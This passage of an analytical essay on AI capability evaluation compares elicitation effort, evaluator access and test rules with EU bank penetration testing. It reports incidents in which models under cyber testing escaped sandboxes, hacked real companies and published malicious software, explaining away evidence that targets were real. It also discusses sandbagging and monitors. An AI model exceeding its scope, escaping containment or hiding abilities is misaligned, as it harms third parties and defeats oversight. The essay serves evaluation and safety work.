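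The equipment factor hardly accounts for test-time compute. When AISI raised the token limit on its narrow cyber tasks twentyfold, leading models could handle much longer tasks. An attacker who rents a hosted model uses standard equipment at either limit, so the equipment score would be the same. One could add a point for each doubling of the token limit, which would fit AISI's finding that each doubling added a similar number of percentage points to the success rate. But nobody has worked out how many doublings are equivalent to a month of an expert's time.

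The methodology's basic model also leaves out attacks that rely on unlikely events, though evaluators can take them into account separately. Such attacks are a minor exception for a security product, but they are the usual case for a language model, since the same setup may succeed on one run in fifty.

The sum is much less informative when elicitation fails. Suppose the biologist and the engineer had worked for the same two months and never reached the threshold. They would have shown that one 19-point attempt failed, but a different set of training examples might have succeeded with fewer points, so they couldn't conclude that the model resists attackers of Moderate potential. Certification evaluators draw similar conclusions because they start with a list of possible attacks, score each one in theory, and try it where necessary. AI evaluators have no comparable list of the ways to elicit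 a capability.

Adding the points also assumes that one kind of effort can replace another. According to the methodology, expertise or equipment can often substitute for time, which is reasonable for many attacks. A layman who types prompts for three months earns 10 points, as does an expert who uses specialised equipment for one day. If the model is sandbagging, the expert may recover the hidden ability through fine-tuning, while the layman may never see it despite earning the same score.

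The point values were published with the caveat that they are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Such rough values are defensible for products whose certifiers can compare new attacks with many earlier ones and correct the table when it produces strange scores. AI evaluators don't yet have enough scored efforts to do this, and new scaffolds and training methods might make any table out of date before they do.

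AI evaluators could still use the factors without adding up their scores. Common Criteria already allows manufacturers to describe an attacker by the level of individual factors, such as an expert with specialised equipment. An AI evaluator could report the person-days, expertise, access, tokens, number of attempts, training examples and date in the same way. Readers could then judge whether a particular misuser might do better, and another team could try to beat the result with the same resources. This would be close to the redefined target of a model plus a stated amount of work.

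### How outside reviewers rate developers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) rated the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a company justifies its elicitation methods as comprehensive enough to match the efforts of potential attackers.

OpenAI scored 90% on this criterion, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, G42, Meta and Google DeepMind 50%, and Amazon 25%. xAI, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere scored zero. The median was about 38%, roughly twice the 18% median for the policies as a whole, so elicitation is one of the stronger parts of policies that are weak overall.

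Companies could score highly without giving figures, though. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic and Microsoft recognise the need to match realistic attackers and list some methods, but give no quantitative details. Scores were lower for explaining how companies account for improvements after training, with no company above 50% and seven at 10% or less. The top score was also 50% for having outsiders replicate evaluations, which could reveal under-elicitation.

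These ratings measure written commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more than its policy promises, or less, and that the scores involve subjective judgement. Companies also revise their policies, so the ratings may be out of date.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the safe development of powerful technologies, looked at published results instead. In November 2025 it took a leading model from each of eight developers and compared the reported testing with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. It found details of elicitation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, it recorded "Not Mentioned". Those five companies may have done elicitation without reporting it, but an outsider would have had no basis for trusting a low score from their tests. Meta's case is a warning against relying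 on written policies, because it got 50% for its commitment to match attackers but had no elicitation listed for Llama 4.

Even the three fuller accounts mostly list methods and numbers of attempts. Anthropic reported results over five attempts on some virology questions, and OpenAI reported results over twelve attempts on hacking challenges. Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. If a model failed every attempt at a task, five failures would rule out only success rates above 45% (with 95% confidence), twelve would rule out rates above 22%, and 50 would rule out rates above 6%. OpenAI said that it used scaffolds, prompts and specially trained versions where relevant, but it didn't specify which tests used which technique.

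The Future of Life Institute's comparison does not list the person-days behind any of these results. Regulators may get some of that information, because signatories of the EU Code must tell the AI Office how they elicited a model's abilities and what resources their evaluation teams had. Signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore be able to compare a team's effort with that of a plausible misuser, while outside reviewers have to rely on lists of techniques.

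## Running the test: access, help for testers, rules of engagement and retesting

Two teams with the same budget and deadline can run very different tests. One may get help when it is stuck while the other does not, and they may have agreed to different limits on what they can test. For large banks and other important financial firms, the EU sets legal rules on these matters in Commission Regulation 2025/1190, which follows the TIBER-EU framework and covers a test from the first notice to the final repair plan.

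### A bank test under EU rules

A test starts when the supervising authority tells a bank to hold one. The bank forms a control team, a few trusted staff who run the test and keep it secret from their colleagues. The control team hires a threat intelligence provider, which studies who might attack the bank and how, and it also hires the testers. If the testers come from outside the bank, their manager normally needs at least five years' experience of such work.

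The intelligence work usually takes about four weeks. The provider collects information a real attacker could find, such as staff passwords on sale online, and proposes scenarios involving different kinds of attacker. The head of the control team picks at least three scenarios, and no more than one may be based on a threat that is only anticipated and possibly fictional.

AI evaluators would find that last rule hard to follow. A bank's provider can study years of recorded break-ins, but evaluators testing whether a model can help with biological weapons have few past attempts to study, and most of those predate capable models. Nearly all of their scenarios would therefore count as anticipated threats.

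Next, the testers write a plan that lists the techniques they may and may not use, the systems they want to reach, the route they expect to take to each, and the help the bank might give them during the test. They then attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks and report their progress at least once a week.

The defenders learn that the attack was a test only after it ends. Within ten weeks, they and the testers replay the attack and compare each step with what the defenders noticed at the time. The two groups also work together on problems the testers did not get to. Finally, the bank gives the authority a plan that sets out the root cause of each weakness, the proposed repair, the people responsible and the risk of doing nothing.

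### Help for testers who get stuck

Under the European Commission's rules, the bank's control team can give testers a leg-up, such as an employee's login or a network diagram, when they can't advance alone and have no other reasonable option, for instance because they are short of time. The testers plan possible leg-ups in advance, and their report must list every one they received.

Suppose an attack has three stages, and the testers have a 50% chance of getting through each in the time available. Without help they reach the third stage in only a quarter of tests, and in the rest the bank learns nothing about its innermost defences. If they get a leg-up wherever they are stuck, they test all three stages every time. The findings are then conditional. For example, the test might show that someone who already has an employee's login could reach the payment system. The bank still has to judge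 how likely an attacker is to get that login, but a gang with a year to work may well get one, so a leg-up can make up for a short test.

Leg-ups also work well for models on long tasks. When Mythos Preview got stuck in the office systems of Cooling Tower in April, AISI learned little about its skill with industrial equipment. Evaluators can start some runs beyond an obstacle like that, and can repeat them hundreds of times from exactly the same point. Suppose a model gets past the obstacle in 10% of runs and completes the task in 80% of runs that start beyond it. Its overall success rate is then about 8%, provided the head start leaves it in the same position as getting there by itself. Ten unaided runs would have had a 43% chance of producing no successes.

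A leg-up is less useful when a task tests knowledge. A hint about the next step in a laboratory procedure may contain the knowledge that the evaluators wanted to test. In a penetration test, by contrast, giving testers an employee's login doesn't make them any better at breaking into the next machine.

### Access that attackers lack

Evaluators can also have help that lasts for the whole test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate three things that a developer can give outside evaluators: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below:

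| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, answers and written reasoning, including from helpful-only versions and with filters off | Outline of the training data, the model's standing instructions, brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluators' own examples, and the probability the model gives each token | The model's settings in use, detailed methods of the developer's tests | At least 20 business days |
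| AL3 | The model's internal activity, and training with an objective the evaluators choose | Detailed contents of the training data, full reports and transcripts of the developer's tests | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues believe the levels match three standards in the EU's Code of Practice, from accepted best practice (AL1) to methods beyond the state of the art (AL3). They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. When they wrote, though, no outside evaluators had tested a closed model with full access to its internals, and those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release had a week or less.

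A helpful-only model resembles an employee's login. It lets evaluators immediately skip refusals that a patient attacker might eventually get past. The token probabilities in AL2 also save time. Suppose the correct answer to a question is three tokens long and the model gives those tokens probabilities of 50%, 20% and 20%. After a single pass, evaluators can multiply these to get a 2% chance of the correct answer. If they could only sample answers, they would need a hundred or more tries for even a rough estimate. But they must know the answer beforehand, which is impractical for a long attack on a network because it can succeed in too many ways to list. If the model reasons before it answers, the probabilities also depend on that reasoning.

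A login saves time for someone testing a bank, but only some kinds of access do so for AI evaluators. Access to a model's internal activity usually takes longer to use, because evaluators have to build a probe, check it against known cases and decide whether to trust it, which the blue team in the auditing game found difficult. Charnock and colleagues say that deeper access can partly make up for a short test, but that evaluators typically need more time to use it.

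Even so, extra access seems to help more in testing hosted models than leg-ups do in testing banks. A leg-up gets testers past one obstacle, while fine-tuning can raise a model's performance across a whole subject and undo some kinds of sandbagging. If the weights are public, attackers can fine-tune the model too, so evaluators have little advantage beyond the developer's private information, such as what the training data contained.

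Access also creates risks. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model in a real cyberattack, and token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues suggest controls from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site work at the developer's offices. The EU's rules for banks address similar risks by requiring testers to provide references, carry insurance and securely delete any passwords they obtain.

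### Rules of engagement when a model does the attacking

In a penetration test of a bank, the rules of engagement bind the people who carry out the attack. Under the EU regulation, testers may not destroy equipment without authorisation, deliberately interrupt critical services or extend the test to systems outside its scope. Afterwards they must remove any back doors they installed. The testers understand these rules, and they and their firm have a lot to lose by breaking them.

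In a test of a model's hacking skills, the evaluators agree to the rules, but the model chooses the actions. The model can learn what is allowed only from its prompt and from what it finds during the test. In 2026, four developers confirmed that models under test had broken into real outside systems.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

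In all four of Anthropic's cases, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a simulated network that Irregular had built. The prompt told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, recognising that the company was real but assuming it was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it realised the system was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

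The cases at Meta and Google were similar. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given Meta's Muse Spark model internet access, Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts such errors with OpenAI's case, in which the AI found its own way out. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test by Irregular in May. One of the companies had the same name as the fictional target, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

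### What the developers concluded

Google concluded that its safety checks had worked. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said Gemini had stopped itself each time before doing further damage, so the company saw no need to announce the incidents. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google did not regard the behaviour as misalignment and said Irregular had since changed its testing processes.

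In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It revised that conclusion by September, after a closer study also found two faults in the models. They showed biased reasoning, explaining away evidence that their targets were real, and recklessness, pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

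Part of Anthropic's study gives a reason to doubt Google's conclusion. The research model stopped in the original run but usually continued the attack when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points. Unless Google did similar reruns, Gemini's three stops are weak evidence that it would stop reliably. Stopping three times out of three is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true stopping rate as low as 37%.

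Clearer rules in the prompt would probably have helped. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. But Anthropic also built a test with a stated scope and no solution within it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. Anthropic cautions that it designed the setup to provoke misconduct, and the models did serious harm only when they thought the situation was at least partly fake. Still, a human tester who found that the only way in was out of scope would normally stop and phone the client.

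Evaluators therefore need ways to enforce the rules as well as state them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now asks of everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test runs in a sealed environment without internet access. Before it starts, evaluators check the seal, have the model try to escape under close supervision and confirm that the task has a solution. Every prompt lists the permitted targets and actions and gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a claim that the model has no access may be false. A monitor follows the run and ends it if the model goes out of scope.

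At a bank, the control team can suspend a test that gets out of control, but it may receive only weekly reports. Anthropic's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so weekly reports would have come too late to stop them. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, Osmonbekov (2026) quotes security company founder Katie Moussouris, who was surprised that developers had not monitored these tests in real time.

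Stricter rules can also lower a model's score. Attackers have internet access, and a model without it may fail at tasks it could otherwise do. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one of its own tests, but the model took unauthorised actions there too. A model that stops because it doubts it has permission also fails the task, so evaluators should count such runs separately from those in which it tried its best and failed. Penetration tests have a milder version of this problem, because the agreed scope restricts testers but not criminals.

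The incidents have also drawn regulators' attention. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research and so doesn't cover such tests. If they are right, the Act sets no limits on a test in which a model might accidentally attack a bank, even though EU law sets detailed limits on people who attack a bank with its consent.

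### Replay and retest

Anthropic's reruns are probably the closest thing AI evaluators have to the joint replay at a bank, with one advantage. Anthropic could restart a model from any point, change a single piece of evidence and see whether it acted differently, which a bank can't do with staff who remember the attack. Capability evaluators could use the same method to learn why a run failed, for instance by correcting one mistake and letting the model continue.

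The bank's repair plan is less useful as an example, because developers can seldom remove a capability. They have to retest mainly because circumstances change. In 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* listed three kinds of event that should lead to a test:

- A model overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks, during training or after release.
- The developer changes the system significantly, for example by adding web search, a longer context window or a fine-tuning service.
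- Outsiders make an advance that affects what users can get from the model, such as a new agent framework, a new elicitation method or a way past its safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits of AI companies. Auditors would list the assumptions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse automatically when an important one stopped being true. They would combine periodic in-depth reviews with extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident, and would monitor fast-changing parts of the system automatically. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

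A developer knows when it has trained a better model or added a tool, but it may not hear about an outsider's new way of using the model. Even if the method is public, someone has to judge whether it warrants a retest, and the only sure way to find out is to run the retest. People publish new scaffolds and prompting methods too often for evaluators to try them all.

Banks also have to respond to outside events, but they get better warning. When someone reports a flaw in common software, the public notice usually names the affected versions and rates the severity, so a bank can check whether it uses them. Elicitation methods have no comparable system of notices. A useful notice would have to state which models a method helps, on which tasks and by how much. Starace's comparison of scaffolds suggests that these effects would vary a good deal between models.

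Evaluators could start with a quicker check. AISI divides its testing into tiers, beginning with automated tests that take a few days. Worrying results lead to a week or two of testing with some manual work, and then to several weeks with full expert red-teaming. A developer could rerun the automated tests whenever an outside advance looked important. But AISI has low confidence that these tests show a model's best performance, and it doesn't yet know how well one tier predicts the next. The automated tests might therefore miss an improvement that takes skilled manual work to bring out.

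A fixed expiry date prompts a retest even if nobody notices an outside advance. If the safety margin is 12 percentage points and the best score attackers can get rises by 2 points a month, the margin lasts six months. Evaluators who need six weeks for a thorough retest should start after four and a half months. But if the score rises by 4 points a month, the margin runs out after three months, before the retest has begun. The six-monthly updates in the EU's Code have the same weakness. It seems best to set a date but retest sooner if something important happens. Someone outside the company should probably decide what counts as important, since a developer that might have to withdraw a product has little reason to look for bad news.

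### Second teams, prizes and auditors

A bank's test report is useful to later testers partly because it covers failures. Under the EU rules, it must list the attack routes and techniques that failed as well as those that worked, the targets the testers did not reach, and any departures from the plan. A similar elicitation report would list the prompts, scaffolds and training runs that didn't help, as AISI already asks its own researchers to do.

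METR's proposed check, in which a second team tries to beat the first team's score, would partly serve the purpose of a second penetration test. If the second team doesn't get a higher score, evaluators can be more confident in the first result, but only to the extent that the teams worked differently. Two teams that use the same published scaffold will probably miss the same things.

Security testers can also use a second team to estimate how many flaws have been missed. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in the bank's network, another finds 10, and six are the same. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so perhaps it found half of all the flaws. That suggests a total of about 20, including four that neither team found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way.

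Evaluators could apply this method to the tasks that each team gets a model to solve. The estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, or all tasks equally easy to solve, but both teams tend to get the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. This will probably be a problem for models, because the coding agents that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested often failed on the same tasks. The method also can't help when evaluators care about a single dangerous task.

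Replication also depends on the developer. Charnock and colleagues point out that a second team needs access to the same model, even after the developer has replaced it with a newer one.

A developer could also open the test to everyone and pay for better scores, as software companies pay outsiders who report flaws. This would probably bring in more ideas than two teams would have. But a software company can repair a flaw once it is reported, while a winning elicitation method would keep working. To run the contest on a dangerous task, the developer might also have to give many strangers a model without refusals. Prizes are therefore better suited to harmless substitute tasks, or to models whose weights are already public. An unclaimed prize is hard to interpret because it may only mean that few skilled people tried, so the organisers would need to record how many people entered and how long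 they worked.

In the United States, outside auditors may soon take on some of this work. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards might cover testing, but neither deadline is specifically for a standard on how auditors test a model, how much access they get or when they retest.

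The companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before the standards arrive. In the EU, by contrast, the authority reviews testers' qualifications before a bank can hire them and approves their plan before they attack. Without a testing standard, AI companies and their auditors will probably settle such matters in private contracts. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders rarely see the terms of these contracts, and that developers can substantially influence what assessors test, when they test and what they publish.
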